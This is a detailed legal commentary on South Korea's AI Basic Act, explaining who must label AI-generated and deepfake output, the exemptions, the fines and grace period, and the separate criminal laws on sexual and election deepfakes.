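The stricter rule applies to output that is difficult to distinguish from the real thing. The Ministry has explained this standard mainly by example. On January 21, 2026, it said animated webtoons, a Korean form of online comic, are not deepfakes and may therefore carry an invisible watermark, according to the news site Digital Today. Shin & Kim's account of the Guideline repeats the Act's phrase about content that is hard to distinguish from reality but includes no score, checklist or viewer test for applying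 it.

The webtoon example shows that the output's appearance matters, not the technology behind it, since the same model can draw a comic strip and produce a convincing photograph. The example offers little help with cases in between, such as a glossy computer-rendered face, a watercolor portrait of a real politician, or a cartoon rabbit in a photorealistic kitchen. The Act also does not specify whose difficulty telling the output from reality counts. A specialist might notice an odd shadow that most people would miss, and a picture that looks false at full size may look real on a phone.

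Since the purpose is for users to recognize synthetic content, the sensible standard is how the output looks to an ordinary user viewing it normally. The watercolor would probably not fall under the stricter rule, even if it shows a real person, because nobody would take it for a photograph. The kitchen is harder to judge because the rabbit makes the whole picture recognizable as synthetic, but someone could crop it out and leave a realistic room. No Ministry example settles either case, and Jeong lists the border between deepfakes and creative work among the questions companies were still asking in April.

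Speech may be the largest area of uncertainty. The Act covers sound as well as pictures, and many voice generators produce speech that listeners could mistake for a human recording. If the test is whether people can hear the difference, much exported synthetic speech will count as deepfake output, including an audiobook read in an invented voice. Hidden labels could then be used mainly for audio that sounds plainly artificial. Jeong objects to treating ordinary text-to-speech, such as a tool that reads books to blind people, like the fabrication of a real person's words. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but Article 31(3) applies whether or not the output is harmful.

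An operator whose tool produces both cartoons and photorealistic pictures could sort them with a classifier, a program that estimates whether each output looks real, and add a visible logo only to the realistic ones. Misclassifying a cartoon as realistic only adds a logo that the rules don't require, but if the classifier mistakes a realistic picture for a cartoon, the operator exports a deepfake output with only a hidden label, in breach of the Guideline.

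If a service exports 100,000 pictures a day, 30,000 of them realistic, and its classifier misses 2% of the realistic ones, the service would release 600 wrongly labeled pictures a day. The operator could reduce that number by treating doubtful pictures as realistic, or eliminate the errors by putting a visible logo on every picture. The logo satisfies both labeling paragraphs, but it would annoy customers who want cartoons without a visible mark.

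### Two examples from creation to download

#### A cartoon image

A customer asks an image generator for a cartoon fox delivering the mail. The sign-up page gave her the required advance notice that the service uses generative AI. The finished picture appears under a banner that reads "AI-generated images". While the picture stays on that screen, the banner is a sufficient label and the picture needs no mark of its own.

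When a user downloads an AI-generated picture of a fox, the picture becomes exported output. Because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, the operator can label it in either of two ways. It can put a small logo in a corner of the picture, which is enough on its own. Or it can leave the picture without a visible label, write "generated by AI" in the metadata or embed an invisible watermark, and state in the download window that AI made the image.

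The second route requires both a message, which gives the customer the one-time notice of the output's origin, and metadata or a watermark, which labels the file. The banner on the website cannot replace either, because the Guideline requires a label on the exported output itself and a notice at the time of download.

#### A 60-second realistic video

The same customer now asks a video generator for a video of a woman at a desk explaining how to renew a passport. The result is a deepfake output, even though the woman is invented and the instructions are accurate, because viewers would have trouble telling it from a recording of a real person.

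The advance notice works as before. When the video plays inside the service, the operator can label it in the player or in the video itself, provided users will clearly recognize the label. A fixed line above the player reading "AI-generated video" should meet that requirement for most adult users.

When the video is downloaded, the operator needs to include an indication that people can perceive for all 60 seconds. A legible "AI" logo in the corner throughout would be enough. A caption that stays on the screen should also be enough, since the Guideline gives the logo only as an example. A logo so faint that users overlook it would fail even if it stayed on for all 60 seconds, because the label has to be clearly recognizable.

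Several labels that would be acceptable for a cartoon video are not enough here. A five-second title card leaves 55 seconds unmarked. An invisible watermark with a message at download informs the customer, but later viewers get no visible warning. A signed C2PA record also gives them no visible warning, however secure its signature. If the operator's main users have poor eyesight, even the permanent logo may not be enough by itself, and the operator should consider adding a spoken notice.

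If the service also lets the customer download the soundtrack separately, the audio file can't show the logo. It is still an exported output with a realistic voice, so it should begin with a short statement that AI generated it.

The table compares what the operator could do when the customer downloads each file, assuming the video is not an artistic or creative work.

| What the operator does at download | Cartoon image | 60-second realistic video |
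|---|---|---|
| Clear logo in the picture, or on screen for the full 60 seconds | Satisfies the rules | Satisfies the rules |
| Notice in the first five seconds only | Not applicable | Does not satisfy them |
| Metadata or invisible watermark, with no message | Does not satisfy them | Does not satisfy them |
| Metadata or invisible watermark, plus a message at download | Satisfies the rules | Does not satisfy them |
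| Message at download, with no label in the file | Does not satisfy them | Does not satisfy them |
| "AI-generated" banner on the website only | Does not satisfy them | Does not satisfy them |

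## Who must label and what is exempt

The customer who downloaded the passport video can post it without adding her own label. She used the generator to make something for herself, so the AI Basic Act treats her as a user, and the company that runs the generator remains responsible for labeling. The same applies to a broadcaster, bank or film studio that uses the generator as she did.

### Offering an AI function or offering a result

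The Ministry's fullest explanation of who counts as an operator is in its guideline on high-impact AI. As Park summarizes it, a business that builds on someone else's AI is an operator if its product performs an AI function for users or its service gives them AI to use. It is not an operator if it uses AI internally to develop its own products or sells what the AI produced.

In practice, the question is whether the customer receives an AI function, such as the ability to type a prompt, upload a photograph or talk to a character, or only a result, such as a finished poster.

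A design agency that makes posters with an image generator and sells them to restaurants is a user, and the Act doesn't require it to label the posters. If the agency adds a "design your own poster" page to its website that runs on the same generator, it becomes an operator for that page, even though it developed none of the technology. A bank that answers customers through an AI chatbot is also an operator for the chatbot, but not for the AI tool its staff use to draft letters.

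People and organizations can be "AI business operators" regardless of size or legal form. Park notes that the term can cover individuals, public institutions and government agencies as well as companies, provided they do business related to the AI industry. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, that industry includes developing, making and distributing products that use AI, and providing related services. A student who sells a face-swapping app can therefore be an operator, while a national broadcaster that airs an AI-made documentary is not necessarily one.

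Companies and other commenters disputed this definition until the end of drafting. On December 24, 2025, the Ministry listed it among five issues in the draft Decree that had drawn significant comment, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025).

### The de-aging film

The Ministry's main example is a film that uses AI to make an actor look younger. Shin & Kim set out the parties as follows:

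| Party | What it does | Role under the Act | Must it comply with Article 31? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Builds the technology that recognizes and alters faces | AI developer (operator) | Yes |
| De-aging service firm | Uses that technology to offer a service to filmmakers | AI-using operator | Yes |
| Film production company | Shoots the film and has the actor's face altered | User | No |
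| Streaming platform | Shows the finished film | Neither operator nor user | No |
| Viewer | Subscribes to the platform and watches | Neither operator nor user | No |

The developer's position is less clear than the table suggests. Shin & Kim list it among the companies that must comply, but they also write that the duties apply to operators that ultimately deliver AI products or services to end users. The Asia Business Daily reported that the duties fall on companies that offer AI "directly" to users. A developer that sells its software to film studios plainly meets that description, but one that only licenses it to the service firm may not, since the service firm deals with the customer. The two companies can avoid this doubt by agreeing in their contract which will add the label, and the developer can build a labeling function into the software.

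The service firm has the clearest duties. Before the film company uses the service, the firm must tell it that the service runs on generative AI. If the firm then produces a shot in which a 70-year-old actor convincingly looks 30, the shot is a deepfake output, and the firm must label it separately when delivering the file. The label can be discreet because the shot is part of a film.

The film company can leave the label out when it edits the shot into the film. As a user, it has no duty under Article 31 to keep the label or tell the audience about the de-aging. Shin & Kim add that the Act provides no basis for penalizing non-operators who remove a mark during distribution.

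The streaming platform is not an operator either, because it supplies a film, not an AI service. Its subscribers are therefore not "users" as the Act defines the term. If the platform let subscribers put their own faces into a scene, it would become an operator because it would be offering an AI function, and it would have to give notice and label the results. It would still have no duty to label the de-aged actor.

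A studio that develops de-aging software and uses it only on its own films should also fall outside the duties, because it offers the public only the film. If it licensed the software to another studio, it would become an operator for that business. Shin & Kim caution that the answer can vary with a company's role and how it operates, so a studio cannot rely on its industry alone to determine whether it is exempt.

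### Games and virtual singers

Shin & Kim treat a game company as an operator if its game lets players interact with AI or generates content in real time.

If a language model writes a game character's replies as players talk to him, the studio has to disclose the use of AI, but it does not have to do so for backgrounds it made with an image generator before release, because no AI is running when players see them.

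Voices are harder to classify. The Guideline's login notice for AI voices clearly covers a character who speaks newly generated lines. But a studio might generate 2,000 lines of dialogue months before release and store them as ordinary sound files. Under the distinction between functions and results, those recordings are like the painted backgrounds. However, Shin & Kim's advice to game companies refers to in-game voices "generated by AI" without excluding stored recordings. A studio that already shows a login notice for its innkeeper could mention the recorded voices in the same notice with almost no extra work.

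The same distinction applies to a virtual singer. An entertainment company that uses AI tools to make her songs and videos is selling the results, so it is a user of those tools. If it opens a chat in which AI answers fans in her name, it is running a conversational service and must disclose the AI. If employees write all her replies, the chat needs no disclosure. Fans can already see that the singer is computer-made, but without a notice they cannot tell whether a person or AI is writing to them.

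### Artistic and creative works

An operator may still benefit from an exception. The exception for art is in the Act itself, in the second sentence of Article 31(3). It changes the form of the label, but the operator must still label the deepfake.

In Park's translation, the sentence covers outputs that are artistic or creative works "or constitute a part thereof", which would include a single de-aged shot in an otherwise ordinary film. According to Shin & Kim, the label can appear at a different time from the main content or take a non-visible form, so that it doesn't spoil the work. An app that generates short dramas could put "Made with AI" on a title card or in the closing credits rather than over the picture.

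The "non-visible" option is riskier because it could mean either a spoken announcement or metadata that no viewer notices. The Ministry insists on labels that humans can recognize, which fits a spoken announcement or a closing credit but not metadata alone.

Most filmmakers are users, so they have no labeling duty for this exception to relax. It mainly helps operators whose own services deliver creative work, such as the drama app, a game that generates realistic scenes during play, or the de-aging firm.

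The allowance for discreet labels on artistic or creative works is much harder to apply to a general video generator. Article 31 does not define such works, and the operator doesn't know whether a customer wants a realistic clip of a weeping politician for a satirical film or a false news story. The operator could ask customers to tick a box confirming that a clip is for creative work, but a fraudster would tick it too. The cautious course is to use discreet labels only for tools built for creative work and to keep a visible logo on realistic video from all other tools.

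### Obvious and internal use

The other two exceptions are in Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree. According to Shin & Kim, all or part of the notice and labeling duties fall away if:

- the use of high-impact or generative AI is apparent, for instance from the name of the product or service, text on the screen, the product's exterior or the output itself; or
- the operator uses the AI only for its own internal business.

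According to CCIA (2025), the 2025 draft had a third exemption for other cases that the Minister might define. Shin & Kim's account of the final Decree lists only two, for obvious use and internal use. The Seoul law firm BKL found the same two exemptions in the Ministry's draft guideline.

#### When AI use is apparent

The first exception removes some notices that would add little, such as a pop-up telling customers that an app named "AI Portrait Maker" uses AI.

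That company's downloaded portraits still need a label, though. The words "all or part" can be read to mean that a suitable product name removes the need for advance notice but not the Guideline's requirement to label exported files. This reading is more sensible because otherwise any operator could avoid labeling its exports by putting "AI" in its brand.

The exception depends on whether the use of AI is apparent. The output can make this apparent by itself, but probably not often. For example, anyone can see that a cartoon fox delivering mail is not a photograph, but they can't see whether a person or a model drew it.

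Deepfake output almost never qualifies for this exemption. A video that people have trouble telling from a real recording does not reveal its AI origin by its appearance, and a caption that reveals it is already a label.

#### When the use is internal

Under the second exception, a company that sells a chatbot does not have to label the meeting summaries its own employees make with it. The exception matters mainly to companies that are operators because of what they sell. A furniture maker that only uses another company's chatbot is a user, so it needs no exception.

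The exemption covers only purely internal use. It does not apply if the chatbot company lets a client's staff use the meeting tool, or if the company broadcasts an advertisement made with its own video generator, since the public sees the result.

The duty may still not apply to the advertisement, because in the Ministry's view a business that offers the public something AI produced is not acting as an operator. Relying on the Ministry's definition would give the company weaker protection than the Decree's exception, because the definition comes from a non-binding guideline.

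#### Harmless uses have no exception

Neither exception depends on whether the output is dangerous. Startup Alliance reports doubts about requiring labels on camera filters, AI voice services used in care, and AI that only assists someone making content. To be exempt, operators of these services must still show that the AI use is apparent or internal.

Dropping the advance notice may help little with a camera filter. A person who taps "make me look 80" knows that software is altering her photograph, but a friend who receives a convincing picture of her as an old woman may not. The argument for dropping the notice therefore does not apply to the exported file.

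### Foreign companies and local representatives

Under Article 4, the Act applies to activities outside Korea that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, as Shin & Kim explain. A California company that offers an image generator therefore has to follow the labeling rules for its Korean customers, even if it has no office, server or employee in Korea.

The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their duties before launching in Korea and to prepare notices in Korean. Using Korean is especially sensible for deepfake output, since an English label may not be one that Korean users "can clearly recognize".

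Article 36 adds a separate duty for larger foreign operators that have no address or place of business in Korea. They must appoint a local representative who does. Under Article 29 of the Decree, meeting any one of these conditions is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
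- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year; or
- a past fine for disobeying an order from the Ministry to stop or correct a breach.

Park describes the last condition more broadly, as any history of administrative fines under the Act, but Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration tie it to a disobeyed order.

A foreign company can be required to appoint a representative even if it does very little business in Korea. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration describes the revenue tests as limited to Korean sales. If worldwide revenue counts, a company that earns $8 million a year from AI needs a representative even if only 500 Koreans use its service. A free app with no revenue can also need one. If it averages 800,000 daily Korean users in October, 900,000 in November and 1.45 million in December,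 its three-month average is about 1.05million, so it needs a representative the following year.

The thresholds do not affect the labeling duty. A foreign start-up with $2 million in revenue and 40,000 daily Korean users does not need a representative, but it must label its output under the same rules as Google.

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two best-known companies that might have to appoint one. Both are large enough, but the duty applies only to operators with no address or place of business in Korea.

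Shin & Kim list three tasks for the representative that some foreign companies must appoint: submitting safety results for the very largest AI systems, asking the Ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the safety measures for high-impact systems. None of these tasks concerns the labeling rules in Article 31, and appointing a representative does not shift responsibility for the company's labels to that person. A company that fails to appoint a required representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

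### Whom the notice protects

In the film example, only the production company, which ordered the de-aging, is sure to receive a notice. The audience may never learn of the de-aging. This illustrates Park's complaint that the notice goes to people who already know about the AI rather than those its output might deceive.

He compares AI rules with environmental law, which protects everyone a hazardous product might harm, not just its buyers. He also suggests that the Ministry's background as a telecommunications regulator added to the confusion. A telephone company has considerable power over its subscribers, so it makes sense for a regulator to protect them. An AI developer usually has no such power over a hospital or a film studio, which can protect itself through its contract.

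Park's most direct criticism is that the Act does not apply to end users, who he says make most deepfakes. He gives no figures for that claim, but the person who posts a deceptive video is often not the company that built the generator. The Act exempts that person as a user, whether the video is a joke or a fraud.

Civil society groups raised a similar problem in 2024, though they generally want stricter rules than Park does. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* quotes critics of the draft Decree who object that hospitals, employers and banks do not have to explain their use of AI in diagnosis, hiring and loan decisions.

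#### The Ministry's case

According to Park, the Ministry chose its interpretation because it worried about burdening every industry. That worry is reasonable, because if using AI to make a product were enough to make a business an operator, a bakery that illustrated its menu with an image generator would have to decide whether the pictures were realistic enough to need a visible logo. Freelance designers and small YouTube channels would have to make the same decision. The Asia Business Daily reported that the Ministry says the duties do not apply to people who use AI as a tool for work or creative purposes.

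Labeling is also easiest at the generator, where one company can mark millions of files automatically. The bakery's picture then arrives with the mark already in it.

This is the best reply to Park, and he accepts part of it. He writes that the stricter rule for exported content in practice directs the notice to third parties instead of the first user. A logo that stays on screen throughout a deepfake video is of little use to the customer who ordered it, but it can inform everyone who watches the video later. But this protection depends on the customer, who has no duty to preserve the logo. The Ministry described watermarks as only "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes.

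#### What each reading of the Act rests on

The disagreement is about Article 2(7), which defines the second type of operator as someone who provides AI products or services using AI that a developer provides.

The Ministry gives more weight to the words about providing AI products or services. A film is not an AI service, and nobody can prompt it, so a film company does not provide one. The definition of a user supports this reading because it covers the film company, which receives the de-aging service. Article 31 requires notice to "users", so the service firm notifies the film company.

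Park stresses the words "by use of". An employer that screens applicants with hiring software uses it in the ordinary sense, but a reseller that passes it on unchanged does not. He also thinks lawmakers more plausibly had organizations that deploy AI in mind, because the EU's AI Act, Korea's model, places many duties on them. He makes this argument mainly about high-impact AI, but the same definition determines who must label.

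Another provision helps Park somewhat. According to NYCU, the Act states that affected people should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main principles and criteria behind AI decisions. Lawmakers evidently intended to protect others besides customers. But the provision covers decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, and does not require anyone to tell viewers where a video came from.

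The labeling duty in Article 31(3) applies to an operator that "provides" realistic sound, images or video by using an AI system. Those words fit a company that publishes synthetic news clips at least as well as they fit the company whose tool generated them, which weakens the Ministry's case for excluding businesses that merely provide what AI has produced. But the duty covers only operators, so a publisher must first meet the definition in Article 2(7), and the Ministry has the better argument that a finished film or clip is not an "AI product".

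Park's reading would also protect fewer people than his objection calls for. If a court accepted that the film company was an operator and the film an AI product, paying viewers might count as users because they received the product, and the company would then have to tell them about the de-aging. But someone who saw a copied scene on social media would have received nothing from the company, and the job applicant in Park's hiring example would still be an affected person, not a user. A new interpretation could extend the notice to more people, but to cover everyone whom synthetic content might deceive, the Assembly would have to replace the word "users" in Article 31.

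## Fines, the grace period, and what users and creators asked

Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the Ministry investigate suspected breaches and issue corrective orders requiring operators to stop or fix them. Article 43 lets it impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which leaves no criminal record. The Act also sets criminal penalties in Article 42, but for leaking official secrets.

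### Which breaches lead straight to a fine

According to Shin & Kim, the sanction for failing to notify users in advance is a fine, while the sanction for failing to label output is a corrective order. Choi names three breaches that can lead to a fine, and failing to label output is not one of them. The three are not telling users that a product runs on AI, not appointing a required local representative, and disobeying an order from the Ministry.

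| Breach by an operator | First sanction | When the Ministry can impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice (Article 31(1)) | Fine | At once |
| No label on generative AI output (Article 31(2)) | Corrective order | If the operator disobeys the order |
| No clear label on deepfake output (Article 31(3)) | Corrective order | If the operator disobeys the order |
| No local representative where Article 36 requires one | Fine | At once |

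Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as a punishable breach, but Choi does not, so it is doubtful whether a refusal alone can lead to a fine.

Suppose the company behind the passport video lets customers download it with no logo, and the grace period is over. The case would go like this:

1. The company breaches Article 31(3) as soon as it delivers the unlabeled video. It owes no fine yet.
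2. A viewer complains, or the Ministry notices the video itself, and the Ministry investigates. It can inspect the company's premises, according to Kim Dong-young, in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* (2026), a report by the news agency AJP.
3. If the Ministry finds a breach, it orders the company to correct it, for example by putting a logo on every realistic video that customers export.
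4. If the company adds the logo, the case ends without a fine, even though unlabeled copies of the earlier videos may still be in circulation.
5. If the company ignores the order, the Ministry can fine it up to 30 million won.

If the company had also failed to tell customers that its service used generative AI, the Ministry could have fined it for that without issuing an order first.

The faster penalty therefore applies to the failure that is often less harmful. A company that leaves a sentence out of its terms of use risks an immediate fine, while a company that exports a thousand unlabeled fake news clips first gets an order and a chance to comply. The difference may be justified because anyone can check whether a notice exists, but deciding whether a video is hard to tell from reality takes judgment. With an order, the operator learns what the Ministry has decided before risking a fine.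 That makes sense for a borderline case such as a glossy computer-rendered face, but much less for a lifelike news clip with no label.

#### How much the penalty matters

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls the Act's approach to enforcement moderate. The maximum fine is very small for a large company. For a foreign operator with 10 billion won in AI revenue, one of the thresholds that require appointing a local representative, it would be 0.3% of that revenue.

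An order from the Ministry could cost an operator more than the fine. Park notes that the Ministry can order an operator to suspend a breach as well as correct it. A company whose video generator had to stop exporting realistic clips until it fixed its labels might lose more than 30 million won in sales within days. For a start-up, answering an investigation could also cost more than the fine.

The start-up news site KoreaTechDesk points out that Korea still cannot enforce its rules against foreign app developers too small to need a local representative. The Ministry has nobody in Korea to serve with an order against them.

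#### Why creators thought the fines were for them

Several news reports left out the corrective order. The news site Semafor wrote that "someone" who fails to label AI content could face a fine of up to 30 million won, without mentioning the order or that the duty applies only to operators. PetaPixel's *South Korea's Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, written for photographers, correctly said that the duty falls on companies, but it also omitted the order. An illustrator who read either report could reasonably have worried about her own uploads.

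### The grace period

On January 21, 2026, the day before the duties began, the Ministry said it would defer enforcement for at least a year. According to Shin & Kim, the deferral covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. A missing label leads to a fine only after an investigation and a corrective order, so the deferral stops the process at its first step.

The grace period will end on January 22, 2027 at the earliest. The Ministry set a minimum of one year, though Cooley and some news reports describe the period as one year long. On November 16, 2026, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo still described it as at least a year. Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *Does Our Company "Use" AI or "Provide" It?*, a column on the news site iNews24, urged companies to use the time to work out which of their services make them operators.

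#### Exceptions for serious harm

The Ministry can still investigate during the grace period in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim give loss of life and human rights violations as examples of the serious social problems that would justify an investigation. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds "national damage", and KoreaTechDesk refers to "major societal harm".

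None of these accounts gives an example involving a label. A cartoon without metadata would not qualify under any of the wordings. An app that produced unlabeled, realistic sexual images of real people might qualify, because the images would violate those people's rights. A generator whose unlabeled fake evacuation order led to deaths might also qualify. In both cases, the missing label would be only part of the harm, and the Ministry would have to decide whether the missing label justified an investigation under this law.

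Accounts also differ on whether the grace period's exception for serious cases covers fines as well as investigations. Shin & Kim apply it only to investigations, while the International Trade Administration applies it to both. The second reading makes more practical sense, because an operator could ignore a corrective order for months if the Ministry had ruled out fines.

#### What happens to breaches from 2026

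The Ministry promised to defer penalties, but not to forgive breaches. This matters little for labels, because the Ministry can fine an operator only for disobeying an order to correct a breach, and an operator that starts labeling before the grace period ends leaves nothing to correct.

Operators that gave no advance notice in 2026 are in a weaker position because the Ministry can fine them for that breach without first issuing an order. In principle, it could fine them later for failing to give notice during the grace period. That would be harsh after a year of telling companies that it wanted to guide them, but an operator can avoid the risk by adding one sentence to its sign-up page.

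#### Help for companies, and the objections

The Ministry set up a help desk for companies unsure of their duties. The Korea Software Industry Association runs it, with staff who include experts who helped draft the detailed rules. Companies can ask questions anonymously, and Digital Today reports that the Ministry promised to keep consultations confidential to protect trade secrets. These protections matter because a company that asks whether its labels are adequate may be admitting that they are not.

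In November 2025, before the Act took effect, civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would harm Korea's competitiveness in AI, according to a Korean newspaper article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The groups' description is close to accurate about penalties during the grace period. But companies that sell to hospitals, banks or foreign customers may have to comply anyway, because those customers can demand it in their contracts.

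### Questions from users and creators

#### Can the Ministry fine a YouTuber for an unlabeled AI video?

The YouTuber is a user, as Shin & Kim explain, so the Ministry has no labeling duty to enforce against her and cannot issue her a corrective order.

This will still be true after the grace period ends, because her exemption comes from being a user rather than from the deferral. Her audience size and advertising income don't matter either, since neither makes a video an AI service.

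The video platform may have its own rules on disclosing AI, and it can remove videos that break them. That is a matter between the platform and the YouTuber, and the Ministry's fines play no part in it. (Lawmakers have proposed separate labeling duties for advertisers, which could affect sponsored videos.)

#### Does a webtoon artist have to label?

A webtoon artist who draws with the help of an AI tool is also a user and does not have to label her comic. The Ministry used animated webtoons as its example of output that the company behind the tool may label with an invisible watermark. The example caused some confusion. PetaPixel, citing The Guardian, reported that cartoons and stylized artwork "must" include invisible watermarks, which sounds like an instruction to artists.

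The artist may therefore publish panels with a hidden watermark without knowing it. She has no duty to look for the watermark or tell readers about it.

#### What about bloggers and small shops?

A blogger who posts an article drafted by a chatbot also has no duty to label it, whether she copies the text unchanged or rewrites most of it.

The same goes for a café that prints an AI-drawn poster or posts AI-written captions.

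But if the café adds an AI chatbot to its website to take cake orders, it becomes an operator. Lee Keun-woo says a business is an operator even if it trained no model itself and only connected its website to another company's.

The café is more exposed to a fine than the YouTuber because the Ministry can fine it for a missing advance notice without first issuing a corrective order. One opening chat message can meet both the notice and labeling duties, so the café should check what its supplier's chat window already displays.

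#### Does older content need a label?

The Act does not require creators to label their videos or pictures, whether they posted them before January 22, 2026 or later.

The answer is less certain for operators. If a customer downloaded a picture in 2025, it left the service before the duty existed, and the operator has no practical way to mark that copy. But many services keep a gallery of past creations. If a customer made a picture in December 2025 and downloads it in March 2026, the service is exporting it while the duty is in force. Neither Digital Today's report of the Ministry's announcement nor Shin & Kim's summary of the Transparency Guideline covers this case. It is safer to label every file at download, whatever its creation date, because export triggers the Guideline's stricter rule. Operators can do this with the same software that labels new pictures.

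#### Does light editing count?

Someone who uses an AI tool to brighten a photograph or replace its background does not have to label the result, but whether such edits require a label matters to the company that supplies the tool.

The Act covers output from generative AI, so an ordinary brightness slider should fall outside it. Erasing a tourist from a photo and filling the gap with invented scenery is closer to the definition of generative AI, because the tool generates new pixels that imitate the rest of the picture. Many apps do both, often with a single "enhance" button. Neither exception in the Enforcement Decree depends on how small the edit is.

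*From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Output Labels* (An Se-jun, 2026) reports that Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues proposed a bill in July 2026 to exempt AI that merely assists with editing, such as by generating a background or correcting colors. The bill suggests that these lawmakers don't think the Act clearly exempts such edits. Until the law changes, developers of editing apps should assume that output with generated scenery needs a label, and that a realistic result needs a visible one.

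#### Can a user crop out the label?

The AI Basic Act does not forbid users from removing an AI label, just as it lets a film company leave the label off a de-aged shot. A person who downloads a labeled video can crop out the "AI" logo and post the rest, or can save a picture in a way that deletes its metadata, accidentally or on purpose.

An operator that delivered a file with a proper label should not be liable if a customer then removes the label. If its terms of use forbid removal, the operator could close the customer's account, but only if it finds out.

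A service that uses generative AI to erase label logos from pictures for other people is providing AI-generated output and appears to be an operator itself. It would then have to label the edited picture again. Such a service is unlikely to comply voluntarily, and one based abroad with few Korean users would be hard to penalize.

A user who removes a label to deceive someone can still be liable under other laws. If she crops the logo off a fake investment advertisement and takes money from viewers, prosecutors can charge her with fraud. They would have to prove both the deception and the loss, and the missing logo would be evidence of the deception.

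### What creators said about labeling

Press coverage in January 2026 mixed the dispute over the AI Basic Act with one over copyright. On January 13, sixteen organizations of writers, artists and other creators demanded that the government withdraw and rewrite its national AI action plan. Kim Dong-young reports this as part of the creative sector's resistance in an article about the AI Basic Act, but the passages he quotes are about copyright. In them, the groups accuse the government of clearing the way for AI companies to use their works without permission and at almost no cost. The passages do not mention labels, so they are not evidence that creators opposed the labeling rules.

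Most complaints about labeling came from the game and content industries. KoreaTechDesk reports concern that visible marks would change how audiences see a work and lower its market value. The Ministry replied that the rule was a minimum safeguard and that companies would have more than a year of guidance first.

KoreaTechDesk gives no sales figures or audience tests to support the fear. The fear has little basis for illustrators whose tools can use hidden labels, but more for people who make photorealistic images or video, since a client who sees the logo may offer less for the work. Creators can lawfully remove the logo, but that does little to answer their complaint, because the rule then works for them only if they undo it.

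Game companies also objected that the rules were vague. Their products are interactive, and Korean law treats them as artistic expression, so they wanted to know what a discreet label would look like in a game. Regulators said games could use methods that don't disrupt the experience, but Kim Dong-young reports that the regulators set no concrete standards. The Transparency Guideline partly meets this objection with methods for AI characters and voices, but it doesn't specify how to handle a realistic scene that a game generates during play.

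A representative of the Korea Internet Corporations Association complained that companies could not calculate their risks because the Act left the method, subject and scope of labeling to the Enforcement Decree. The government had already issued the final Decree when KoreaTechDesk published the remark on January 22.

Individual artists may want AI companies to disclose more, particularly about training data, because they own copyrights. Those who also use AI tools may at the same time want fewer marks on their own work.

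### Laws that can punish an individual for a deepfake

People who have no duties under the AI Basic Act can still commit a crime with a deepfake. The two most important laws cover sexual images and election campaigns. Both apply to individuals, and the Ministry's grace period does not affect either.

#### Sexual deepfakes

Article 14-2 of Korea's special law on sexual crimes covers synthetic material that uses a real person's face, body or voice in a sexual way against that person's will. Since an amendment of October 2024, the penalties have been as follows:

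| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Making or distributing the material | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| Distributing it online for profit | At least three years in prison |
| Possessing, buying, storing or watching it | Up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won |

Before the amendment, prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the material. Now someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague commits a crime even if he keeps it on his own phone. A label is no defense, because the crime is using the person's likeness without consent, whether or not viewers are fooled. If the material depicts a minor, making it carries at least five years in prison under a separate child protection law.

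Police received 921 reports of deepfake sex crimes between January and October 2024 and arrested 474 people, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*. The tougher penalties applied only from mid-October, so these figures provide little evidence of their effect. Police were already pursuing individuals under the older version of the law more than a year before any AI company had a duty to label.

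#### Election deepfakes

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act has applied since January 2024. It describes deepfakes in nearly the same words as Article 31(3) of the AI Basic Act, but it binds everyone, including candidates, campaign staff and ordinary supporters.

From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post deepfakes for campaigning. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. During this period, the ban covers even labeled deepfakes and those that are neither false nor insulting, such as a flattering video of a supporter's own candidate.

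Before the 90 days begin, people may use deepfakes in a campaign if they label them as AI-made. Someone who leaves out the label risks an administrative fine of up to 10 million won. So individuals can have a labeling duty in Korea, and they can be fined for breaching it without first disobeying an order.

The ban for the local elections of June 3, 2026, began on March 5. A supporter who used a video generator to show her candidate giving a speech he never gave, and posted the video on February 20 to win votes, would have had to label it. Posting it on March 20 would have been a crime even if it was labeled. Under the AI Basic Act, she would have been a user on both dates, and only the company behind the generator would have had to mark the file.

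## What companies have found unclear since the rules took effect

### How prepared companies were

Few start-ups felt ready as the duties approached, with 98% of those in Startup Alliance's December 2025 survey saying they were unprepared. Worried companies may have been more likely to respond, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

MarkAny, a Korean security company that sells watermarking technology, says small companies were confused about the cost of complying and about whether their labels would meet international standards. It gave start-ups a free software kit that combines C2PA records with visible and invisible watermarks, according to Bang Eun-ju (2026), in *MarkAny Helps Companies Respond to the AI Basic Act*. This account comes from the vendor and doesn't include the number of companies that used the kit. Start-ups using the kit still have to work out which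 of their outputs need which label.

A company first has to know where it uses AI. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Hwawoo, recommends in *Our Company Needs an "AI Map"* (2026) that companies list every AI tool they have, including subscriptions that single departments bought and tools employees use unofficially. Lee Keun-woo, also of Hwawoo, adds that a company has to classify each service separately and review the classification whenever it changes a feature.

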